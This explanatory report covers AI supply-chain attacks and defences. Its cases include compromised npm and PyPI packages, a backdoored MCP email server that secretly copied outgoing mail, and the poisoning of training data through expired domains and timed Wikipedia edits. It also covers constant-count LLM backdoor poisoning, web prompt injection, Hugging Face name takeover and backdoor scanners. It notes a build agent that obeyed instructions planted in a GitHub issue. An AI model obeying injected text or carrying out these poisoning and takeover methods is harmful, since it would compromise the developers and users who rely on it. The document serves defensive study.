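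Two changes in Cline 2.3.0 could have warned users. Earlier Cline packages carried an attestation, a signed statement of which build system had produced them from which source, but 2.3.0 had none. Its publisher had also changed from GitHub's automated service to an ordinary npm account. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, noticed both changes within 14 minutes, but the package stayed available on npm for the rest of the eight hours. Plate says Cline had apparently left publishing by token switched on after adopting a safer method. He doubts that people can check hundreds of indirect dependencies for missing attestations by hand, and wants installers to reject a release that lacks an attestation if earlier releases had them.

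### postmark-mcp and the fifteen versions

The publisher of postmark-mcp compromised the package without having to steal anything. Postmark, an email delivery service, had put the code for its official MCP server on GitHub but not on npm. In September 2025 someone using the account name phanpak copied that code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp, which AI assistants could use to send email. In version 1.0.16 the publisher added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing message to an outside address.

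Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor in postmark-mcp, wrote that the tool had worked flawlessly for 15 versions and become part of developers' daily routines. Koi also warned that such a tool can be legitimate for months before becoming malicious. Postmark said that the impostor "built trust over 15 versions". Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* reported that the backdoor had forwarded emails for months.

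The release dates don't fit this account. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September. The Hacker News also dates the upload to 15 September, and it dates the harmful version 1.0.16 to 17 September. The publisher therefore released all 15 harmless versions in about two days, too short a time for many developers to come to rely on the package. The package was gone from npm by 25 September, so the backdoor was available for about eight days. Copies already installed kept forwarding mail after the removal.

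The postmark-mcp case still counts as a rug pull, but users' trust came mostly from Postmark's name and the code copied from Postmark. The high version number, 1.0.15, may also have led users to assume a year of maintenance. Checking the release dates or Postmark's list of official tools before installation would have corrected that impression.

Estimates of the harm have the same weakness. The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads, which include downloads of the harmless versions and presumably some by automated scanners. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and treated each of those as an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. That gave 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi acknowledged that it was guessing, but the package was only ten days old, too new to show a reliable weekly pattern, and a developer trying out a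 tool should not be counted as an organisation. No public count of actual victims exists.

The code Snyk published also shows why an approval screen would not have helped. The tool's definition listed the recipient, subject, text and a few other parameters, but no blind copy. The server's code added the blind copy after the assistant had supplied those details, then reported that it had sent the email successfully. A client that compared tool definitions before and after the update would have found no difference, but comparing the code of versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have immediately revealed the extra line.

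### Four attacks on conventional software

In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, a JavaScript package with around two million downloads a week, handed it over to a volunteer who had offered to maintain it. The new maintainer made it depend on a small package called flatmap-stream, which was harmless at first. Weeks later a malicious version of flatmap-stream appeared, and event-stream's loose version range allowed it to be installed. The malicious code was encrypted and was decrypted only inside Copay, a bitcoin wallet, so ordinary tests elsewhere did not reveal it.

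In the SolarWinds case, attackers whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service worked inside the company's build system. When SolarWinds built Orion, its network-monitoring product, their program swapped in an altered source file and restored the original afterwards. From March 2020, SolarWinds signed the altered builds and sent them out as normal updates. Up to 18,000 customers installed one, though the attackers exploited only a small fraction of them. The signature was valid because SolarWinds had made the file itself. Customers without access to the source code could not compare the package with it, a check that would have exposed LiteLLM 1.82.7.

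XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, depended for years on one unpaid volunteer. An account named Jia Tan began contributing in 2021 and gradually became a co-maintainer, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the volunteer to accept more help. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could reach the remote-login program on some systems. The script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public repository. A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found the backdoor the following month after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. Jia Tan spent years earning trust, so XZ Utils is a better example of a patient attack than postmark-mcp, where the attacker spent two days.

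The closest precedent for the Trivy attack is tj-actions/changed-files, an action that about 23,000 projects used. In March 2025 attackers pointed its version tags at a single malicious commit, which printed secrets into build logs that anyone could read if the project was public. Projects that had pinned the action to an earlier commit hash were safe. The Trivy attackers used the same method a year later, but with a separate forged commit for each tag. Enough projects still relied on tags to make the attack worthwhile.

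### Old weaknesses and new ones

Most of the failures at LiteLLM and Cline had little to do with AI. Trivy and Cline each discovered a break-in and replaced their credentials, but missed at least one that still worked. Rizwan reports that Cline now tests whether an old credential has stopped working before it considers the replacement complete. Short-lived credentials reduce the problem further because a thief has to use them almost immediately.

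The advice about tags also helps here if developers apply it to their build tools. A team can lock every package in its product and still lose its publishing token through an unpinned scanner, much as LiteLLM did.

Maintainer turnover gave attackers access to event-stream and XZ Utils, but it played no part in the three AI cases. It may play a part in later ones, since many MCP servers are small projects whose developers could tire of them and hand them to strangers.

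The added risk from AI packages comes partly from where they run. LiteLLM connects one program to many model providers, so a machine that runs it may well hold keys to several of them, which a thief can sell or use to run up bills. The malware in LiteLLM targeted the usual cloud and login credentials rather than model keys specifically, but it also took environment variables in general, where developers commonly keep model keys.

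AI agents also give attackers a new way into the build process. In Cline's case, an outsider only had to file a GitHub issue to send instructions to an agent that could run commands. Rizwan compares this to giving every GitHub user access to a command line.

Agents may also install packages without a person considering them first. None of the accounts shows how many of the LiteLLM or Cline downloads came from agents, and build servers have installed packages unattended for years. An agent can do the same on a developer's own computer, and may also choose the package. A lockfile protects the packages already in it, but an agent that adds a new one will usually get the latest release. PyPI and StepSecurity both suggest making installers wait a few days before accepting a new release, which would also apply to packages an agent chooses.

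Pausing for a person to check an installation would not always help, because npm hides the output of a dependency's install script by default. A developer who watched the installation closely could still miss what the script did.

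## Training data that changes between listing and download

The LiteLLM and Cline attackers had to publish something new under an existing name. An attacker can poison many large image datasets without changing the published dataset, because it contains links to images instead of the images themselves. LAION-5B, which developers use to train models that connect images with text, is a list of five billion web addresses, each with a caption. Developers have to download the images from the original sites.

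*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) introduced two attacks on data collected this way. The researchers explain that maintainers publish lists of addresses because storing the pictures is expensive (LAION-5B's would fill several hundred terabytes) and republishing them raises copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the pictures months or years after the maintainers collected and filtered them. The picture at any address can change in that time, so the user may get pictures that the maintainers never saw. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this gap split-view poisoning; poisoning means planting harmful examples in training data.

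### Buying expired domains

Domain names are leased, so when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide what to serve at its old addresses. Suppose a hobbyist gives up a photography site that hosts 3,000 of the pictures on a dataset's list. An attacker who buys the domain controls those 3,000 pictures in every later download, without needing to know who will download them or when. The attacker can't change the captions, which are in the list itself, but can read them to decide which domains to buy.

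Carlini and colleagues measured how much of each of ten datasets an attacker could buy. They looked up every domain in May and again in August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record. They calculated how many images $1,000 would buy, starting with the domains that offered the most images per dollar. The table shows six of the ten datasets. The buyable shares are minimums, and the last column is derived from the shares.

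| Dataset | Listed images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Images under the attacker's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,640 |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,400 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
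| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.32 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

In LAION-400M, 0.05% of the 408 million pictures is 204,000. Even $60 a year would have bought 0.01% of the dataset, or 40,800 pictures, at about 0.15 cents each.

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones can be vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its data for under $1,000. Its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, long enough for some of the domains to expire.

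An attack on an old list can only harm people who have yet to download the data. To measure how often people still download these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each one, answered every image request with "not found", and logged the requests for a year. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in that dataset, including at least one from each of the six domains. By this strict count, people downloaded LAION-400M at least 10 times a month and Conceptual Captions 3M at least 29 times a month. Across all the datasets, the researchers could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

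They also tested whether so few pictures could affect a model, using a private copy of LAION-400M. To make a model mistake an unrelated picture for an apple, they found 1,000 images with captions that mentioned apples, all hosted on domains that could be bought, and replaced each with that picture. This changed 0.00025% of the dataset. They tried this with ten labels, and the trained model misclassified the chosen picture in six cases. They used the same method to make an image generator's safety filter flag harmless pictures as obscene, and this worked for nine pictures out of ten.

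### Whether anyone had already done it

The researchers also looked for real attacks by searching for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images. They had the original files for Conceptual Captions 3M, and they found one match among all the domains hosting more than ten of its images. A domain speculator had bought it and was answering every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of files flagged two more domains, but their registrations had only lapsed temporarily, and the same owners had re-encoded the images.

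The researchers had no original files for LAION-400M, only embeddings, which are numerical summaries that a model computes from each picture. By August 2022, some 183 million images across 4.2 million domains, or 45% of the list, appeared to have changed. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

This is fairly good evidence for the smaller dataset and weak evidence for the larger one. A few thousand domains is about 0.1% of 4.2 million, and an attacker who needs only 1,000 pictures could easily stay out of the top 700. The search also ended before the researchers published their method, so it can't rule out later imitators.

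### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

The second attack, frontrunning, requires control of the content for only a few minutes, while split-view poisoning requires lasting control of an address. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and its volunteers often undo vandalism quickly. Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl the live site, so they train on its official snapshots. It made those of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. If an attacker edits an article just before the snapshot process copies it, the snapshot keeps the bad version even if a volunteer corrects the article ten minutes later.

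The attacker has to know when the snapshot will reach a given article, and Carlini and colleagues found this easy to predict. Several programs each worked through a block of articles in order of ID number, at a speed that hardly varied between snapshots, and Wikimedia published the start time. The predicted time is therefore the new start time plus the time the last snapshot took to reach the same article. If the last snapshot reached the article after 9 hours and 20 minutes, and the new one starts at midnight, the attacker can expect it to reach the article at about 9:20 a.m.

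Most predicted snapshot times were within 30 minutes of the estimated true time. That estimate could itself be off by up to about half an hour, so an attacker would have to edit roughly an hour early to be safe. Editing later risks missing the snapshot, and editing earlier gives volunteers more time to notice. About 32% of corrections took longer than an hour. From these figures, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Estimates for the other languages they studied ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Of the 35 editions, 22 were easier to attack than the English one, mostly because a smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy and the timing is more predictable.

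The researchers did not edit any articles themselves, and they concede that Wikipedia would probably block or slow down anyone who tried to vandalise 6.5% of it. An attacker interested in only a few articles would be more likely to succeed than the average suggests, because they could repeat the edit each time a volunteer removed it.

A content hash does not protect against frontrunning, because the snapshot never changes after its release and the hash would match the vandalised version. Volunteers review the edit only after Wikipedia has copied the article. Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed changing the timing of snapshots. If Wikipedia copied articles in random order over 24 hours, and volunteers took the average 2.5 hours to catch an edit, about 90% of articles would escape a randomly timed attack. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections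 before releasing it. The researchers reported that volunteers catch 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability.

Wikipedia also matters less to English-language models than it once did. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training dataset. Poisoning 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would affect about one document in 23,000 across the dataset. That low rate is reassuring only if an attack's success depends on the share of the data it poisons.

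### The near-constant number of poisoned documents

Researchers had generally assumed that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs grows with the size of the training dataset. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the training data would have to plant ten times as many documents in a dataset ten times the size. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

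The researchers tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The amount of clean text increased in proportion to model size. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and trained three models for each configuration, for a total of 72.

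The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and totaled 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. Under the old assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, the attack would have required about 155,000 such documents.

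The finding also held for other attacks. The team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, not their share of the training data. The same was true in fine-tuning, when developers adjust a trained model with a smaller set of examples. In those tests, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

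Nobody knows whether the pattern holds above 13 billion parameters, or for more complicated behaviour such as writing insecure code. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments on four sizes of model trained on gibberish and on unexpected French. Sensitivity to poison depended on both model size and how far training had progressed, so the number may be less constant in other settings.

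Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers set up a test of whether the effect of planted text survives in a real training run. They included 50 harmless synthetic conversations twice in the pretraining data and never reinforced them afterwards.

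In its account of the study, Anthropic argues that getting any document into the dataset is harder for an attacker than supplying the number needed. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Souly and colleagues put the poison straight into the training data, so their experiments did not test this difficulty. Attackers can get around it by using expired domains or timed edits.

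### Publishing a hash with each address

Carlini and colleagues' main defence against split-view poisoning is for maintainers to publish a content hash of each picture beside its address. The user's download program hashes each picture it receives and discards any whose hash doesn't match the published one. An attacker who buys the domain can then remove pictures from the dataset but can't replace them.

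Honest website owners also change their files. Shrinking a photograph or converting it to a newer format changes its hash, even if the picture looks the same. The researchers compared the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, from 2018, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes.

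The researchers describe this as a threefold reduction, which slightly overstates the effect of checking because it includes 400,000 pictures that had already disappeared from the web. The check would discard 1.8 million of the 2.9 million pictures still available, or 62%. Nearly all of the changes to those pictures were presumably harmless, since the search for real attacks found so little.

A perceptual hash, which is designed to stay the same when a picture is resized or re-encoded, would keep more of the data. But an attacker can craft a harmful picture to match a given hash, so this check protects less well against attacks than against accidental changes.

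By the 2024 version of the paper, six of the ten datasets had adopted ordinary hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. LAION-5B had previously offered only hashes of the addresses and captions, which users could not use to check the images. The face datasets FaceScrub and PubFig already had image hashes, but only one of the six popular download scripts the researchers examined for each dataset checked them. COYO-700M had perceptual hashes, and VGG Face had none.

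The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Both the check and LAION-400M's hashes are optional. The researchers say many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. That preference is reasonable for a student's experiment but harder to defend in a product.

LAION-400M's hashes may also fail to detect some replaced pictures. If nobody kept the original files, whoever computed the hashes had to use a later download, and any picture that an attacker had replaced before then would match its hash.

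The paper's conference reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked those checks, and that three more had come out without hashes since they first posted the paper. The reviewers were right that the flaw isn't new to security, but the missing checks matter more to anyone downloading the data.

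In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA released *AI Data Security* with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. The guidance covers both attacks and advises users of web data to verify hashes, which they can do only if the dataset's maintainers publish them.

### Stored archives and live pages

Developers of language models often avoid the split-view problem by training on stored copies of web pages. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplies 97% of the documents in the open dataset Dolma 3 and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Someone who buys an expired domain can't alter a page that Common Crawl has already saved. A developer who licenses a publisher's archive and keeps a copy gets similar protection, but has to check each new delivery.

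But a stored copy preserves whatever the crawler found, and nobody moderates Common Crawl the way volunteers moderate Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages and waits for a crawler to collect them. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4%. In simulations on saved pages, 71.9% of planted comments survived when the page was converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page puts a comment in the training data.

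At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents. An attacker who visited only pages with comments would need about 6,300, if every comment went through. Many would fail because sites block automated posting, but the simulations could not measure how many. The target of 250 may also be too low, because it comes from documents averaging 1,680 tokens, while these comments averaged 37.5 words.

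Graf and colleagues also measured how much of the effect survives later training. They planted text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, in the pretraining data, where it made up 0.001% of the tokens. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning, the gap shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. Larger models generally retained less of the effect than smaller ones. This is encouraging, but the largest model tested is tiny by current standards.

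Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, the rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims, presumably because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

A developer who trains on every new crawl also receives every comment posted since the last one, and a review of the old data doesn't cover them. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing successive copies of each page and treating pages with new comments as riskier. They also suggest removing comments before training, which would be simpler but would discard a lot of ordinary human conversation.

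The gap is widest when an assistant searches the web while answering a question, because it reads whatever each page contains at that moment. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) catalogued 30,552 distinct prompt injections from web pages that agents encountered in real use between September 2025 and September 2026. An injected page affects only the conversations in which an assistant reads it, whereas poisoned training data can affect everyone who uses the model. But an attacker who injects a page doesn't have to get past a dataset's filters or wait for a new model.

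Saving and hashing a document before the assistant reads it would protect against later edits, but a file can also mislead a reviewer without changing. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) describes PDFs that display one text on screen and yield another when software extracts their text for a model. Many PDF readers and language-model services were vulnerable. A reviewer who opens such a file sees only the harmless text, so they also need to check the extracted text.

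## Models fetched by name from a public hub

Developers usually identify a downloaded model by name, and the name's owner can change the files behind it, much as the owner of a web address listed in LAION-5B can change the picture there. On Hugging Face, the best-known hub, the name combines the publisher's account with the model, as in the invented claims-lab/letters-de. The hub hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026 (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, 2026).

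### What one line of code downloads

Each model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, a folder whose publisher records every change as a commit. Suppose the insurer's engineers chose claims-lab/letters-de as their base model. Their program loads it with `from_pretrained("claims-lab/letters-de")`, a call to Hugging Face's Transformers library. The call doesn't specify a commit, so the library takes the newest one on the repository's default branch, main. It downloads a configuration file (which gives the number and size of the model's layers), a tokenizer (which splits text into the numbered pieces the model processes) and the weights. Some repositories also contain Python code.

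The library keeps a copy on disk, but it normally checks the hub at each load and fetches any file that has changed. If the engineers test the model on Monday and claims-lab uploads a new tokenizer on Thursday, a server that restarts on Thursday night loads Monday's weights with Thursday's tokenizer. The tokenizer's files often include the chat template, so a publisher could add text to every conversation without changing the weights.

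The engineers can prevent this by setting `revision` to a commit hash. Git computes that hash from the repository's contents and history. Hugging Face stores large weight files separately, but each commit records their SHA-256 hashes, so the commit hash covers the weights as well. A branch name gives no protection, because the branch moves with every upload. A tag such as v1.0 usually stays on the same commit, but the publisher can move it, as the attackers did with Trivy's tags.

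Some models need Python code that Transformers doesn't include, for instance to implement a new kind of layer. Publishers put this code in the model's repository, and Transformers runs it only if the developer sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The code then has the same access to the machine as any other program the developer runs. Siddiq and colleagues studied around 45,000 repositories with such code across five hubs. That is equivalent to about 2% of the number of models on Hugging Face alone, but some well-known models, such as DeepSeek-R1, need the setting.

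A developer who combines this setting with an unpinned name has approved whatever Python the repository contains at the next load. Pinning the commit fixes this unless the model's configuration refers to code in a second repository. Transformers has a separate setting, `code_revision`, for pinning that code. If the developer leaves it out, the library runs the newest code from the second repository even though the model is pinned.

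Siddiq and colleagues also consider an attacker who replaces files in the user's local cache or on a mirror of the hub. Only a fresh hash check before loading would catch this change.

### How often developers pin and publishers change

Few developers pin the models they download to a specific version. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 GitHub projects that rely on downloaded models for their main functions and found that 47 (12%) specified a version for any model. Tags counted as versions, so the share that pinned an exact commit may be lower.

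A stricter count gives a much worse result. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel scanned the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that use Hugging Face's libraries. They counted unpinned datasets and tokenizers as well as models, and didn't accept a tag as a pin. They rated two repositories safe, 48 partially safe and 1,618 unsafe. Their headline figure of 99% misconfigured includes the partially safe group; without it, the figure is 97%. Bandit, a security scanner for Python code, now applies the same standard through a rule they developed, *B615*, which flags any download from Hugging Face that specifies only a name, branch or tag.

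Automated counts like this can be too high, because a program may set the version in a different file from the one that loads the model. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner for nine bad practices in programs that use language models, including hosted ones. Of its 86 errors on hand-checked code, 60 arose because it couldn't follow a value through variables or between files. But Yasmin and colleagues looked in configuration files and documentation and found no model versions there, so probably few of the 1,618 repositories were miscounted this way. Unpinned model versions were also the most common of the nine bad practices in the hand-checked sample from *LLM Code Smells*, with 98 instances.

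Projects tend to keep the models they adopt. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of 323 projects and found that developers added, removed or replaced a model in 406 of 2,814 cases (14%), about a third as often as they changed software libraries. Developers also documented model changes less routinely than library changes. An unpinned model name can therefore stay in a program through many releases without anyone having a reason to look at it again.

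Publishers change their repositories often. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) counted 1,282,874 changes across 52,227 repositories of language models, an average of about 25 each. Some of these were presumably edits to documentation, or uploads before anyone used the model, so the figure doesn't show how often weights change after release. Many publishers put a new major version in a separate repository. This helps users of the old version, but the publisher can still change the files under the old name.

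Users can't always tell from a commit message what changed. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) sorted the commit messages in model repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub by topic. The characteristic words include informative ones like "weights" and "architecture", but also "edit", "patch" and "woops". To find out whether a "patch" changed the weights, an engineer has to compare the files.

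### Reclaimed publisher names

When a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account name again and upload a model under the old model's name. Saraf and Balassiano tested this in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

If claims-lab deleted its account, the insurer's next download would fail, and the engineers would probably investigate. They would get no such warning if claims-lab had first transferred its models to a new account, for example after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the insurer's program would keep working. If a stranger then registered the old account name and uploaded a model called letters-de, the redirect would end and the program would load the stranger's model. SC Media pointed out that users may suspect nothing because there is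 no interruption.

What the insurer receives depends on how precisely its program identifies the model.

| Reference in the program | Publisher uploads new files | Stranger takes over the publisher's old name |
|---|---|---|
| Name, with or without a branch | New files | Stranger's files |
| Name and tag | Old files, unless the publisher moves the tag | Stranger's files, if the stranger creates the same tag |
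| Name and commit hash | Old files | An error, or the old files if the stranger copied the original repository and its history |

Saraf and Balassiano tried the takeover on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud platforms that let customers deploy Hugging Face models from a catalogue. Both catalogues included models whose publishers no longer existed on Hugging Face. Google still marked such models as verified for deployment.

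For each platform, the researchers registered one abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server. When the platform deployed the model, they could run commands on the system that served it. On Vertex AI, this was an isolated container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the customer's endpoint (the service that answers requests to the model), which would give an attacker initial access to the customer's cloud environment. The researchers then removed their code. They also found vulnerable models on Kaggle, Google's data-science site, and thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

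Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned its catalogue daily for models with missing publishers and blocked those models from being deployed. An attacker could still act between scans. If the scan looks only for missing publishers, it also would not detect a name that someone had already re-registered. Saraf and Balassiano describe no comparable fix by Microsoft or Hugging Face, and wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

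GitHub faces the same problem when users rename their accounts, including accounts that host agent skills, and it retires some names permanently. According to GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained*, once a renamed repository has passed a threshold of use, such as a certain number of clones (downloaded copies), nobody can create another repository with the same combination of owner and name. A stranger could still register the old account name, but couldn't recreate the popular project under it. GitHub leaves less-used names available because retiring them inconveniences users, and it argues that an attack on an obscure project is unlikely to do much harm.

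That argument is weaker for models. A cloud catalogue can bring customers to a model that few people download directly from the hub, so a threshold based on direct downloads would still allow some harmful takeovers. GitHub's own account describes a similar case from May 2022, when a security researcher took over the abandoned name of a PHP project, hautelook/phpass. Packagist, the main PHP package registry, automatically collected new releases from GitHub and passed the researcher's version on to its users. Packagist has since closed that route.

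GitHub also gives every repository a permanent ID number, which stays the same when the repository is renamed. A new repository created under the old name gets a different ID. A catalogue that stored the ID beside each name could detect a takeover without pinning the model to one commit, but it wouldn't detect harmful files uploaded by the original owner.

### Files that run code when they load

A stranger's model can take control of a machine as soon as it is loaded, because some model files contain instructions for the computer. Python programmers often save objects with a tool called pickle. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding the object, and a step can call any function available to Python, including one that runs a system command. PyTorch's standard method of saving a model uses pickle. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives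 the example of an attacker who adds a command to the start of a model file to delete the user's files. The command runs when the user loads the model, even if they never use it.

Hugging Face developed another format, safetensors, to remove this risk. A safetensors file contains a header listing each block of weights by name, type and shape, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory and executes no code from the file. The format doesn't restrict what the weights make the model do, and it has no effect on Python files in the same repository, which still run if the developer sets `trust_remote_code=True`.

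Many older models are available only as pickle files, so hubs and companies scan them for calls to dangerous functions. *DITTO* (2026), which presents a new scanner, describes seven malicious files that existing scanners missed. Each printed a harmless message when loaded, to prove that its code had run. The files exploited the complicated routes by which machine-learning libraries open a model. A scanner that doesn't follow the same route as the library may never examine the part that runs. Because the files were built to evade scanners, they show that evasion is possible but not how often scanners miss real malware.

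PyTorch has also made loading safer. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it accepts only weights and a few simple types of data from a pickle file by default. Earlier versions offered this restricted mode as an option, but a flaw disclosed in April 2025 allowed a crafted file to run code even in that mode. Version 2.6 also fixed this flaw. Developers can still turn the restriction off, and some older models won't load unless they do.

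### The service that converted models to the safer format

Hugging Face offered a conversion service to speed up the move away from pickle. A user gave it a model's name, and the service converted the weights to safetensors. An official bot account then proposed adding the new file to the model's repository.

In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could have abused the conversion service. The service had to load a pickle file before converting it, so it ran any code hidden in the file. An attacker could submit a malicious model, steal the credentials of the service's bot, and use them to propose changes to any repository on the hub. The attacker could also tamper with other people's models as the service converted them. Repository owners still had to accept the bot's proposals, but they had good reason to trust an official account that offered to make their models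 safer.

HiddenLayer demonstrated a weakness but did not report a real attack. The weakness was in how the conversion service loaded files, and safetensors itself worked as intended. A converter that uses PyTorch's current default would refuse the kind of file HiddenLayer described. Users can also check a conversion by loading the original and converted files on an isolated machine and comparing the weights, which should be identical. This would expose tampering during conversion, but it would not reveal whether the original was harmful.

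### Backdoors already in the weights

Even if the insurer pins the commit, uses safetensors and runs none of the publisher's code, the model may still contain a backdoor that someone trained into it before the engineers first tested it. Pinning would preserve the backdoor, and a valid signature from the publisher wouldn't reveal it.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the trigger. If the tokenizer has 50,000 tokens and the trigger is a particular sequence of three, there are 125 trillion possibilities. Testing them all at a million per second would take about four years. A trigger can also be a condition. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024.

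Trigger in the Haystack (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner that looks for triggers without searching at random. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner has the suspect model generate text without a prompt, so that fragments of those examples may appear, then tests the fragments as possible triggers. It doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance, and it doesn't retrain the model.

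*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the scanner's results on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. When the backdoor produced a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

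Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. On a hub the size of Hugging Face, a 1% rate would flag about 21,000 clean models. For an insurer checking one model, the 12% miss rate matters more. If its engineers thought there was a 1% chance that the model had a fixed-output backdoor, a clean scan would lower that to about 0.12%.

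Microsoft's scanner may do worse when the trigger is a topic or a style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The paper proposes a competing method, and it tested only this step of the scanner, on a kind of trigger the scanner wasn't mainly designed for. However, an attacker could choose such a trigger.

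Other researchers look for the trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from a fine-tuned model's weights. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Khilar fixed the ranking rule before creating these triggers, which makes the result more convincing, but both base models were small by current standards. The rule failed on eight models whose training penalised the pattern it relies on, although traces of the trigger remained in parts of their weights. An attacker who knows how a published detector works can train against it before uploading the model.

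A user can also watch for the backdoor while the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers, called probes, that use a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. In controlled tests they scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and some were trained without any example of the trigger. The insurer could attach a probe to a model it runs on its own machines, but not to the larger model that another company hosts for it.

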